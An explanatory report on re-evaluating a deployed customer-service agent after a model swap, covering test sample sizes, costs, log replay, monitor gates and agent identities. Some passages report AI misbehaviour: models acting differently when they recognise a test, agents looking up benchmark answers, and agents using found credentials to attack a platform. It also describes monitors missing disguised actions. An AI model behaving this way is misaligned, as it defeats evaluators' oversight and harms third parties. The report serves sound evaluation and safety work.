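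Pairing reduces this number. If both agents struggle with the same scenarios, comparing them within each scenario removes the difficulty they share. With $\rho = 0.5$, the requirement falls to about 392. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

The retailer still has too few payout tests and could easily miss a three-point fall, which would mean 600 more failures a year. One hundred scenarios are not enough even with pairing, and 500 truly independent runs would be enough only with pairing.

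### The bill and the calendar

Model fees for agent tests are modest by the standards of corporate software. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 agent tests across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per test. They cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

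That second figure is probably too high. It relies on the leaderboard's cost records, which Liu found were exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs because the software counted some model calls twice. One evaluation of Claude Opus 4.1 on fifty airline tasks was listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99, or $1.50 per task. The retailer's invented price of $0.40 is therefore low but not absurd for customer service.

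A complete comparison takes three passes through the suite: the old agent, the new model with the old prompt, and the final agent on a held-out suite of the same size. The three passes cost $7,200 in total. Supporters of full re-runs can fairly argue that automation has made the re-runs cheap, since a few dozen misdirected payouts could easily cost more.

The argument holds for running the tests, but much less for establishing that the results can be trusted. Public prices for human grading and red-teaming of agents are scarce, so this estimate uses assumed figures for review time and pay. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each conversation and costs $40 an hour, grading 6,000 runs takes 500 hours and costs $20,000, more than eight times the model fees for one pass. Casey and colleagues call a manual process "prohibitively expensive" given how often models are retired and how many products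 each retirement affects.

As a compromise, they had three people grade 146 answers and used those grades to measure how often automatic graders were wrong. The best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers on the company's test set, but also 38% of the wrong ones. Because the sample had so few wrong answers, the true figure for wrong answers could be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

A grader that passes 38% of failures raises the upper bound on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.8/n$. If it found no failures in the retailer's 300 message scenarios, the bound would be 1.6% instead of 1%. Payout accounts are easier to grade, because a program can compare the account number in the database with the right one.

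Red-teaming, in which people look for new ways to make the agent fail, is harder to automate. Re-running the attacks that failed against Sonnet 4.5 is a poor substitute for having people look for new ones that work on Sonnet 5.5.

The engineering work also takes time. To prepare for future migrations, Tripathi and colleagues drew 110 test questions from Tursio's production workloads. They found it slow to write questions with good coverage, and people still had to check the results by hand. A retailer with a good test suite could finish within Anthropic's 61 days, but one that has to build its suite first might not.

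Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, describes how much notice the main providers give. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its recent retirements. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and three of its reasoning models to shut down on the same day, October 23, 2026.

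On GitHub, a site where developers share software, Kim then traced thousands of code changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models and 13% for an OpenAI service shut down with a year's notice. Only 4.5% of the messages that accompanied the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Developers don't write down everything they do, and public code includes many hobby projects, but testing evidently hasn't become routine even though test runs are cheap.

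New models appear far more often than old ones are retired. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, puts the median time a model leads its capabilities index at about seven weeks. A retailer that switched to each new leader would need about seven full re-evaluations a year, at roughly $50,000 in model fees and, if each took two weeks of engineering, more than three months of work. A deployer can ignore most releases but eventually has to replace a retired model, which Verint has had to do about once every 12 months.

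### Failures that a full re-run misses

A full re-run gives the retailer current results for every action class in the suite, using the agent that will go into service. The retailer does not have to predict which actions the swap affects, and the re-run can reveal failures where no one expected them. However, the results do not cover situations unlike those in the suite.

A suite can become too easy. Before their main study, Xu and Wu screened 30 items from each of several public benchmarks and counted those that at least one of the three GPT models passed between 10% and 90% of the time. Only two of the 30 MMLU-Pro items and eight of the 30 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, qualified. Each model almost always passed or almost always failed the rest, so those items showed little about how the models differ.

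Easy scenarios are still worth running because they would show if a new model had lost an old skill, but they do not show where the new agent starts to fail. If both of the retailer's agents pass all 600 record-reading scenarios, the retailer has used half the budget to confirm that the new agent can still read records, and needs harder scenarios to learn more.

Other gaps come from what the old agent could not do. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 never combined a payout change with a refund. A more capable successor might settle a complaint by changing the payout account and then sending the refund to the new account. It could still pass every refund and payout scenario, since none covers the combination.

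Reading the logs can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Adding the provider's benchmark results to the retailer's own does not make up for missing tests. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two sound findings support a larger claim only if they concern the same system and conditions, or if further evidence connects them.

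A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models often can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

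It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) compares how safely models behave in chat and when controlling simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% when it did not. Two other open-weight models showed the same tendency. This does not prove that the suspicion caused the caution, since models may be more likely to suspect a test when the danger is obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct answer. It then poured the liquid because it decided that the testers probably wanted it to.

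Other studies suggest the effect is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The paper also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in tests even if it never mentions them, so the absence of such mentions does not show that the results are unaffected.

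The $3/n$ bound assumes that the agent treats a real customer as it treats a simulated one. If the retailer's agent recognised every test and the ratio for DeepSeek applied, the upper bound of 600 payout failures a year would rise to about 975. That is a pessimistic illustration, and the retailer can reduce the risk at little cost. It can replace invented customers and tidy order numbers with details modelled on real conversations, then use EvalDetectBench's software to measure how easily models still identify the suite as a test. Staff could also check the first few hundred payout changes that real customers request after the switch.

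## Re-running only the evaluations of high-risk actions

Half of the 6,000 runs in the retailer's approval suite cover record reading, and only 500 cover payout accounts. In a scoped re-evaluation, the retailer would rerun only the refund and payout tests on Sonnet 5.5. It could use the runs it saves for more payout tests.

Software engineers have worked for about thirty years on choosing which tests to rerun after a change. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the classical approach, in which a selection method is "safe" if it picks every existing test that an edit could affect. Tools find those tests by tracing dependencies between parts of the program. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's agent, points out that a change to an agent does not directly reveal which test questions it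 affects. After a model swap, a safe selection would therefore be nearly the whole suite. A deployer who tests only high-risk actions accepts that the new agent may have got worse at something else, and assumes that the damage would be small.

### Ranking the action classes

The case for re-running only the high-risk evaluations depends on how the deployer ranks the agent's actions. Existing rules on material change classify the model swap as a whole, so the deployer has to rank the actions itself. It can rank them by how much harm one failure does (stakes), whether anyone can undo it (reversibility), and how many people or accounts one fault can affect before someone stops it (reach).

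Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 and updated in May, offers a starting list of high-risk actions. It advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages. It also advises approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, and for actions that exceed limits set by users, such as a maximum purchase amount.

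The Authority wrote this list to help organisations decide when a person should approve an action, but a deployer can also use it to decide which tests to repeat. Changing a payout account qualifies because it edits sensitive data and determines where later payments go. Refunds qualify because they are payments, and messages qualify because sending an email is irreversible. If one trigger were enough, the retailer would retest three of its four classes, for $1,200. To retest fewer, it has to weigh the triggers against each other.

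| Action class | Harm from one failure | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a payout account | Money goes to a stranger | Rarely | Every later payment to that account |
| Issuing refunds | The retailer loses the price of an order | Sometimes | One order, or many if a trick spreads among callers |
| Sending messages | Usually confusion | No, but a correction can follow | One customer, or thousands if the tool allows bulk mail |
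| Reading records | None while the data stays inside the agent | Not once the data has left | As many records as one query returns |

The retailer would probably put payout accounts first and refunds second. The order of the other two depends on the tools. If one database query can return 50,000 customers' details, reading records belongs near the top, however harmless it sounds. If the retailer capped the number of records per conversation, it could keep reading records at the bottom.

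The triggers for unusual behaviour and user-defined limits are less useful for choosing tests, because they depend on what happens in a particular conversation. They work better as limits that software enforces while the agent runs.

### Which earlier evidence still counts

A deployer can reuse some of its earlier evaluation work after a model swap. Reynolds describes each tested claim by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A model swap changes the object and the period. In his account, an update reopens only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Evaluators can often reuse task definitions, rules about which cases to include, reference answers and scoring procedures, as well as evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the tested build changes materially.

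For the retailer, this might look as follows.

| Evidence from March | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Payout scenarios and the correct account number for each | Keep |
| Definition of a failure | Keep |
| Tests of the phone confirmation, which runs outside the model | Keep |
| Accuracy of the automatic grader on messages | Recheck on a sample of the new agent's messages |
| Share of wrong payout changes that staff notice | Measure again |
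| Pass rates for all four action classes | Replace, or record as unknown |

The staff need to be measured again even though they have not changed, because the share of errors they catch can depend on the model they are checking. In an invented example from Reynolds, lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts written by several AI systems. The better systems mostly leave out a relevant court ruling, while the weaker ones mostly invent citations. Omissions are harder to spot, so the 90% average overstates how well the lawyers check the better systems. Sonnet 5.5 might likewise propose fewer wrong payout changes than its predecessor but justify them so convincingly that staff approve more of them.

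As the last row of the table implies, the old agent's pass rate on record reading is not evidence about the new agent, even if the retailer chose not to repeat the test. In another of Reynolds's invented cases, a law firm tests a drafting assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and tolerates defects in 3% of the reviewed memos. One clause memo has a defect, which gives an upper bound of 2.35%, so the claim about clauses is supported. Eighteen notice memos have defects, which gives a lower bound of 5.90%, so the claim about notice periods is defeated. Good results on clauses cannot make up for bad ones on notice periods. The firm has no observations of a later build of the model, so Reynolds marks the claim about that build "unresolved".

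An honest attestation of the retailer's agent would likewise state that the agent passed the refund and payout tests on Sonnet 5.5, and that the retailer last tested messages and record reading on Sonnet 4.5.

Reynolds argues that how much to retest should depend on the stakes, how little of the change anyone outside the provider can see, and how broad the claim is. The size of the update probably matters too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports severe losses after major overhauls of a model and smaller losses after successive refinements. That study concerned models that judge search results, so it only indirectly supports testing an agent less after a minor update. The step from Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 is unlikely to count as minor.

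### Replaying the log

The retailer also has records of thousands of real conversations with the old agent. *agent-risk* sets out what a deployer can learn from such logs before a change goes live. It calls each recorded run an episode, and the method has five steps:

1. Declare the change, how to value an episode that the new rule cuts short, and the standard for approval. The deployer must also justify two assumptions: nothing else changes, and the agent does not react to the change in advance.
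2. Replay each episode under the old and new rules until the first step at which they act differently.
3. Read off what the log settles. An episode in which the rules never differ keeps its recorded outcome. One that the new rule stops keeps the harm done before the stop.
4. Resolve the episodes that would have continued differently. The deployer can match them with similar logged cases, rerun them from a saved state, or calculate bounds from the best and worst possible outcomes.
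5. Decide whether the evidence meets the standard, or identify what is missing.

If a stop adds no later harm, the probability of harm after the change has three parts:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, same throughout}) + P(\text{harm before a stop}) + P(\text{harm, continued differently})$$

A sufficiently detailed log supplies the first two terms, while the third usually needs new runs.

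Suppose a second model, the monitor, scores how risky each of the agent's tool calls looks, and the scores in one episode are 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. Every call currently goes through. The retailer is considering a gate that blocks calls scoring above 0.94, so it would first intervene at the third call. If the gate ends the conversation there, the log shows what would have happened, provided it records when any harm occurred. If the gate only refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would do next, because the agent has never had a call refused.

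On 300 test episodes, a log that recorded when the harm occurred was enough to certify that a stopping gate would keep harm to at most 6.4% of episodes. Without the time of the harm, the lowest limit that could be certified was 15.9%.

The main experiment used a command-line agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Harm meant breaking one of the sandbox's rules, for instance by using the network. The researchers logged 7,200 episodes with every call allowed, then considered two gates that would refuse risky calls and let the agent retry. They would approve a gate only if the 95% upper bound on harm was at most 25% and the 95% lower bound on task success was at least 37%.

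| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Episodes with at least one refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns | Rejected | Approved |

Both ranges from the log alone include 25%, so the researchers could not decide either case from the log. To narrow the ranges, they restored the sandbox to the moment of the first refusal and let the agent continue. For the strict gate, 4,271 episodes contained no refusal, and 387 of those were harmful. In another 92, the refusal came at the last step, and 23 of those had already caused harm. The remaining 2,837 needed reruns, and 730 of those were harmful. In total, 1,140 of the 7,200 episodes were harmful, or 15.8%. Live runs led to the same decision on both gates.

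The reruns took 31,706 agent calls, about half as many as a live test large enough to reach both decisions in at least 90% of random samples. This comparison leaves out the log's 102,779 calls. If they are included, the live test takes fewer calls, 0.47 times as many as the log and reruns together. A business that logs its agent anyway can reasonably leave them out, but it would also need saved states. The researchers stored 16,456 saved states, which took up 441 gigabytes.

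Saved states may be easier to provide in customer service. In a simulated airline booking system, the researchers restored the database by replaying the logged changes. They used the log and 159 reruns to predict that the agent would break the airline's booking rules in 49.75% of episodes, and the live figure was 49.83%.

### Old logs and a new model

All of these experiments changed a gate and kept the model, so they don't show whether half the agent calls could also be saved after a model upgrade. The same researchers did give a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes, and it reproduced none of them. The old model reproduced all 99 under the original settings, but only two after a change in low-level serving software and one after a change in numerical precision.

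Replay therefore established nothing about the new model, and the researchers did not estimate its harm. They conclude that such a release needs similar logged cases, bounds or new runs from the first step. New runs from the first step are a fresh evaluation. The retailer could repeat the replay exactly only if its provider let it fix the random seed and the serving software.

Long conversations make matching harder. If two agents agree at each step with probability $a$, and the steps are independent, the share of episodes that match throughout $T$ steps is

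$$a^T$$

If each step independently has a 95% chance of agreeing with the log, 60% of 10-step episodes match it throughout, but only 8% of 50-step episodes do. Real disagreements may cluster in certain episodes, which would make the decline slower. In a test that changed one retry gate rather than the model, the share of episodes that still matched fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40. With independent steps at 77% agreement, almost no episodes would have matched after 40.

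The retailer might try a looser comparison of tool calls alone, since it cares much more about whether both agents change the same account than about whether they word their replies alike. This would produce more matches, but customers respond to the wording, and the agent reads its earlier messages before deciding what to do. Ignoring the wording is valid only if it makes no difference to what follows, and the retailer cannot confirm that from logs alone. The researchers proved conditions under which matching logged cases works but did not test this part of the method.

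Logs are still a good source of test cases. The retailer could take 500 conversations in which the old agent changed a payout account, restore each one to the point just before the change, and let Sonnet 5.5 continue. This tests the new model on the high-risk decision with realistic customers. However, the old model wrote the agent's earlier messages in every conversation, and the new one might have asked different questions.

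The starting point of a test can change its result. In an experiment with two agents working one after the other, the second agent broke a rule in 11.5% of runs when it took over the first agent's workspace, but in 17.8% when it started the same task from a clean one. Tests from saved copies of the first agent's workspace came within half a percentage point of the true figure. The retailer should therefore start some payout tests midway, with the notes and order history a real conversation would have produced. It should start others from the customer's first message, so that the new model also handles the identity check.

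### The cost of a scoped re-evaluation

Repeating the refund and payout tests takes 1,500 runs and costs $600, a quarter of the price of the full suite. The evidence on payout accounts is as strong as in a full re-run because the retailer runs the same 500 tests.

The retailer could spend $1,200 of the $1,800 it saves on running 3,000 different payout scenarios, which would lower the $3/n$ bound to 0.1%. This would give stronger evidence on payout accounts than a full re-run. The last plan in this table also adds a small random sample from each class that the retailer would otherwise skip.

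| Plan | Runs | Model fees | Upper bound on payout failures after a clean result | Scenarios tested for messages and record reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full suite | 6,000 | $2,400 | 0.6% to 3% | 900 |
| Refunds and payouts only | 1,500 | $600 | 0.6% to 3% | 0 |
| The same, plus 3,000 new payout scenarios | 4,500 | $1,800 | 0.1% | 0 |
| The same, plus 100 scenarios from each skipped class | 4,700 | $1,880 | 0.1% | 200 |

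These prices exclude the cost of writing the scenarios. If each new scenario takes someone ten minutes at $40 an hour, 3,000 of them take 500 hours and cost $20,000, far more than any plan in the table. As long as nobody tunes the prompt on them, the scenarios can be reused at later swaps, which reduces the cost to $5,000 per swap over four swaps. Generating them from a few templates would be quicker but would yield fewer independent tests. Scenarios drawn from the logs reflect the real mix of customers but may include too few fraud cases.

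An agent that fails on 0.03% of payout changes, or six a year, would also have only about a 41% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%, or 32 a year. The retailer should decide before the tests whether it would accept that bound, as Reynolds recommends for evaluations in general.

Methods for running fewer of the existing tests suit a company that is choosing between models, but the retailer has to know whether one particular protection has disappeared. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) selects small sets of agent tests using information such as task descriptions, without access to the model's internals. It judges a set by whether it ranks agents in the same order as the complete benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* estimates the full score from past results and a partial run, and acknowledges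 that its accuracy measures do not directly test whether the method detects regressions or supports release decisions. A reduced suite could correctly rank Sonnet 5.5 above Sonnet 4.5 and still omit the few payout scenarios that only the new model fails.

### Harm from actions ranked as low-risk

The most serious objection to scoped testing is that harmless actions can combine into a harmful sequence. Suppose a caller persuades the agent to read out the email address on someone else's account and then to send a security code to a different address. The caller phones the retailer's staff and gives them the email address and the code, and an employee changes the payout account. The agent only read a record and sent a message, so tests limited to refunds and payouts would not have covered the conversation.

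The two-agent experiment is the closest evidence on combined behaviour. The first agent broke a rule in 16.9% of runs and the second in 11.5%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have broken a rule in about 2% of runs, but they did so in 8.5%. Some tasks probably made both agents more likely to break a rule, so this does not prove that harmless steps add up to harm. But it does mean the retailer cannot calculate the risk of a sequence by multiplying failure rates from separate tests.

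Scenarios that run from the customer's first message to the final state of the accounts would help. The tester checks where the money went and what information left the company, instead of grading each action. But even with four action classes, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five actions, and each can involve different customers and amounts, so the tests cover only the sequences that someone thought of or sampled.

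Runtime limits can block some dangerous combinations that the tests miss. Software outside the model could hold any refund to a payout account that changed in the past week, or refuse to send security codes to an address not on file. Fresh attestation before a high-impact operation would not block these combinations, because it confirms only which configuration is running. Runtime limits stay in place when the model changes, but they cover only the combinations someone listed and can miss a fraud spread over several conversations.

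The retailer also has to test how the new agent reacts to a limit. With the lenient gate in the sandbox, harm would have been 24.5% if every refusal had ended the episode. In live runs it was 28.8%, because the agent could carry on after a refusal. In a separate test, the researchers told the agent about a gate that stops risky episodes. The gate then stopped 181 of 400 episodes, up from 153 when the agent did not know about it, but harm was the same.

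Another objection is that a new model may use old tools in new ways, which even a full re-run can miss. The retailer may have ranked sending messages as low-risk because the old agent used the mail system only to answer customers. A more capable agent might try to settle a delivery complaint by emailing the customer's full record to the courier, which its permission to send mail allows.

Ranking each tool by the worst action its permissions allow would avoid this mistake, but it could rank most classes as high-risk and leave the retailer few evaluations to skip. The retailer would first have to narrow the permissions, for example by letting the mail tool write only to the address on the customer's record. It could also compare the new agent's tool calls with the old logs and have staff review any kind of call that has not appeared before. This would catch the email to the courier, but it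 would miss an ordinary-looking refund the agent issued for a bad reason.

Another objection is that the retailer made its ranking while watching the old model. This affects judgements about which failures are likely more than it affects stakes and reversibility, which depend mainly on the payment system and the bank. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, fixed set of valuable tests, covering core workflows and past failures, that runs whenever the model or its provider changes. Past failures are worth including, but they show where the old model was weak.

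A better ranking uses some results from the new model. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) divide a test suite into groups of similar cases that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed. They use the old version's logs to learn which patterns of behaviour tend to precede failure. They then run a few cases from every group on the new version, look for changes in those patterns, and begin further testing with the groups most likely to have got worse. On software-repair tasks, this method found worsened groups earlier than a random order for every dataset and testing budget they tried.

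A random order is a weak baseline for comparison, and the groups still come from the old version's results. If the old agent passed all 50 cases in a group and the new one fails five of them, a random sample of three cases has a 72% chance of missing all five failures. Muse and colleagues also look at signs of trouble other than pass or fail results, which may help, but they designed those signs for programming agents. The retailer would have to find its own, such as how often the agent skips a question about identity.

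A random sample from every skipped class is simpler. Running 100 message scenarios and 100 record-reading scenarios once each costs $80, and a clean result puts an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate in each class. The sample will almost certainly reveal a problem if the new agent fails one scenario in ten, but if it fails one in a hundred, about a third of samples will show no failures. A failure in the sample would be a reason to run the whole class, at $600 for messages or $1,200 for record reading. If both samples contained failures, the retailer would end up running the full suite.

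## Issuing a new identity and granting permissions afresh

An agent issued a new identity starts with no permissions, whereas a scoped re-evaluation leaves all its existing permissions in place, including those for actions nobody has retested. The retailer gives the agent on Sonnet 5.5 its own identifier and credentials, which the payment system does not recognise, so the agent cannot issue refunds until someone grants it that permission.

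This addresses a problem that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity non-profit, calls "identity drift". According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the term describes an agent whose capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. Kantara's draft report, *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), notes that a change of underlying model may alter an agent's identity or its trust level. The report lists risks but does not assess how likely they are or how to reduce them.

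A new identity stops permissions from carrying over, but it provides no evidence about behaviour. With a new certificate, the agent will handle a refund request exactly as it would have with the old one. Tests or supervised work must provide that evidence, and the new identity only ensures that the agent gets no permissions until they do.

### From the old agent to the new one

The retailer first creates an identifier that no other agent uses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, recommends that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also favours short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens over long-lived keys. Organisations that run their agents on shared API keys would have to give each agent its own credentials before they could replace an identity, because revoking a shared key also cuts off every other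 program that uses it.

Next, the retailer decides what the new agent inherits. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) sorts an agent's files into versioned software, private state (such as its memory, credentials and unfinished work) and retained records such as logs. Zhao and Zhao designed their procedure to preserve an identity when the model changes, but a deployer that replaces the identity has to sort the same files. The retailer could copy the returns policy and the warnings about stolen email accounts, and hold back the old agent's free-form notes until someone has checked them. It should not copy the credentials, which would carry over the old permissions.

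The new agent might repeat work that the old one left unfinished, such as a refund sent just before the switch but not yet confirmed. Zhao and Zhao's software records each intended action under a unique key before carrying it out, so a payment system that recognises the key can ignore a repeat. If the payment system can neither ignore repeats nor report whether the refund went through, the software must stop rather than risk paying twice.

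Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to Claude, and it kept its identity, memory and record of past tasks. In a supervised study, another agent moved from Codex to a system called Muse and back five times, and completed its task each time. The trials were few, and Zhao and Zhao do not claim that an agent behaves the same after the move.

The retailer then grants permissions one at a time, and the wording of each one matters. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on 32 attacks that disguised a forbidden action. A monitor that checked only the action's name let 75% of them through, while one that traced what the action affected let none through. The second monitor worked on a restricted set of actions in a test environment, and nobody knows how to build a reliable one for all kinds of action. A permission that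 says "may use the mail tool" is close to a check by name. "May email the address on the customer's record" limits the action's effect, and ordinary software can enforce it.

Before the new agent acts on anything, it can run in shadow mode, in which it receives copies of real requests and proposes actions that nobody carries out. It can then handle a small share of real conversations, which engineers call a canary deployment. They watch how the new version does on that share, then either move everyone over or go back to the old version.

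A small share of traffic yields little evidence about rare actions. With 5% of the traffic, the retailer's new agent would handle about 38 payout-account changes in two weeks. Even if it got all of them right, its error rate could still be as high as 8%. Separate identities help during this period because the payment log shows which agent issued each refund. With a shared credential, the retailer would have to work that out from other records.

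The retailer can withdraw each class of permissions from the old agent when the new agent takes it over. This keeps the old agent available as a fallback for payout accounts while the new one issues refunds. It also avoids a long period in which both agents hold every permission.

Finally, the retailer links the two records. If a customer disputes an October refund in December, someone has to find out which agent issued it, on which model and with whose approval. The new agent's entry should therefore point to the old identifier and give the date of the change. The retailer also has to keep the old agent's public key, because revoking a credential should prevent new actions but leave old signatures verifiable. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed security layer for the protocol many agents use to reach their tools, likewise keeps the full audit trail when an operator deactivates an identity.

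### Refunds under human approval

At first, the new agent can only read. It looks up orders and drafts replies, which staff send. The retailer does not give it the mail tool yet, so that it cannot send out the data it reads.

The agent then proposes messages, later refunds, and finally payout-account changes, and an employee approves each proposal before it takes effect. Suppose the agent handles 300 messages and 100 refunds a day, and each approval takes five minutes at $40 an hour. The $3/n$ bound applies to an unbroken run of correct proposals as it does to tests.

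| Action under approval | Correct proposals in a row | Upper bound on error rate | Time needed | Cost of review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sending messages | 300 | 1% | 1 day | $1,000 |
| Issuing refunds | 300 | 1% | 3 days | $1,000 |
| Changing a payout account | 3,000 | 0.1% | 55 days | $10,000 |

300 refunds without an error bound the error rate at about 1%, or 365 wrong refunds a year. The retailer might accept that, since a wrong refund costs the price of one order. It is unlikely to accept 1% for payout accounts, which would mean 200 misdirected accounts a year. Establishing a bound of 0.1% there takes 55 days. The three stages together take 59 of the 61 days before Sonnet 4.5 retires, even if the new agent handles every request from the start. With a tenth of the traffic, the payout stage alone would take a year and a half.

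Supervised work has some advantages over testing. Writing and running 3,000 new payout scenarios would cost the retailer about $21,200 the first time, twice as much as supervising 3,000 real changes. Under supervision, the agent also deals with real customer behavior, and an employee can stop a mistake before any money moves. However, most customers are honest. If one refund request in 200 is fraudulent, there is a 22% chance that 300 requests include no fraud. The retailer would still need its fraud scenarios, and it should run them before the supervised stage begins.

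The retailer should also count errors across all the refunds the agent proposes, including those staff reject. If staff correctly reject five of 305 proposed refunds and the 300 they approve are all correct, the approved refunds contain no errors, but the agent was still wrong in 1.6% of cases. Nobody will correct such errors once the approval step ends.

NIST also warns of consent fatigue, in which users who see too many requests click "allow" without thinking. It compares this to attacks that flood someone with login prompts until the person accepts one. If the retailer's staff notice only half of the wrong refunds, 300 apparent successes put an upper limit of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%. The retailer can measure what share of errors staff catch by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and having the system block any that staff approve.

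### Costs outside the retailer

Some of the agent's permissions come from customers. Suppose 2,000 customers have allowed the agent to look up parcels in their courier accounts. Such grants often use OAuth, a standard for letting software act on someone's behalf. Otsuka and colleagues explain that OAuth is designed for situations where the person is present to consent when the software requests access. If the courier registers the new agent as a separate program, each customer has to consent again. A related standard can send the request to a customer's phone, but some people will ignore it. If a quarter did, 500 customers would lose the service without choosing to.

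Business partners also need to accept the new identity. A payment company, for example, may keep an allowlist of the agents whose requests it accepts. Refunds will fail until it adds the new agent, and the retailer has no control over how long that takes. The retailer should send its partners the new identifier well before the switch.

Old credentials can also stay active after the switch. Biometric Update reports that the risks Kantara identifies include orphaned identities, which remain after an operator retires an agent, and dormant credentials that someone else can exploit. Even after Sonnet 4.5 is retired, the old agent's refund token may still work for anyone who has a copy.

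Other agents might also find such a token. NIST warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used them to attack it. Those credentials may not have been orphaned, but the attack shows that agents can use working credentials they find.

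Zhao and Zhao's software marks the old agent as out of date and rejects any further work from it. Slack and other outside services do not check that mark, so a copy with working credentials could keep using them. The retailer therefore has to revoke the old agent's credentials at each service, which requires a complete list of those credentials. Short-lived tokens make this easier, because any that the retailer forgets soon expire.

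### Keeping the identity constant

Because of these costs, some researchers want an agent's identity to survive upgrades. Designs differ in which changes require a new identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe a strict framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. The retailer could not use it because the provider keeps the weights private.

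Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, take the opposite approach for robots controlled by language models. A certificate for such a robot refers to a hash of its identity. Most deployment software puts the version of each component into that hash, so the identity changes with every upgrade. ICAN-DEPLOY includes the names of the robot's capabilities, such as "grasp", but leaves out their versions:

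$$\text{identity} = H(\text{prompt} \,\|\, \text{policies} \,\|\, \text{capability names} \,\|\, \text{persona} \,\|\, \text{runtime version})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, the policies are two files of rules, the persona is the profile the operator assigns, and the runtime is the software that runs the robot. Upgrading "grasp" from version 1.0 to 1.1 changes none of the inputs to $H$, so the certificate stays valid and every log entry carries the same identity. Adding a new capability or editing a policy does change the hash.

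In 100 upgrades of a simulated robot arm, the hash never changed. When Qin and colleagues added versions to the formula, each upgrade produced three different hashes. This confirms that the software follows the formula, but the choice of what to include made the result almost certain. They discuss this objection and point to the second experiment as evidence that the property can fail.

Under the design, retraining the model that controls the arm's movements counts as a new version of a capability. Qin and colleagues do not discuss replacing the language model that plans the robot's actions, which is the counterpart of the retailer's model. The formula does not include that model, so replacing it would leave the hash unchanged as long as the prompt and the runtime version stayed the same. A version of the scheme for the retailer's agent would probably treat the move to Sonnet 5.5 as no change.

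ICAN-DEPLOY therefore keeps a certificate valid without showing that it is still deserved. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a later version of "grasp" might use much more force under the same identity, and they rely on separate checks to prevent that. One of those checks would be risky for the retailer, because the software puts an upgrade into full service if it receives no traffic during its observation period, which lasted 30 seconds in the experiments. Half a minute without any payout-account changes would count as a pass.

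Their main argument for a constant identity is that upgrades can be too frequent for new ones. If a million robots were each upgraded once a week, certification databases, insurers and regulators would have to receive a million new identities a week, and revalidating a certificate typically takes hours or days. The researchers accept that new identities suit products with infrequent updates, such as cars, whose electronic control units they say are upgraded monthly. The retailer has one agent and may change its model about once a year, so by this reasoning a new identity each time would be practical.

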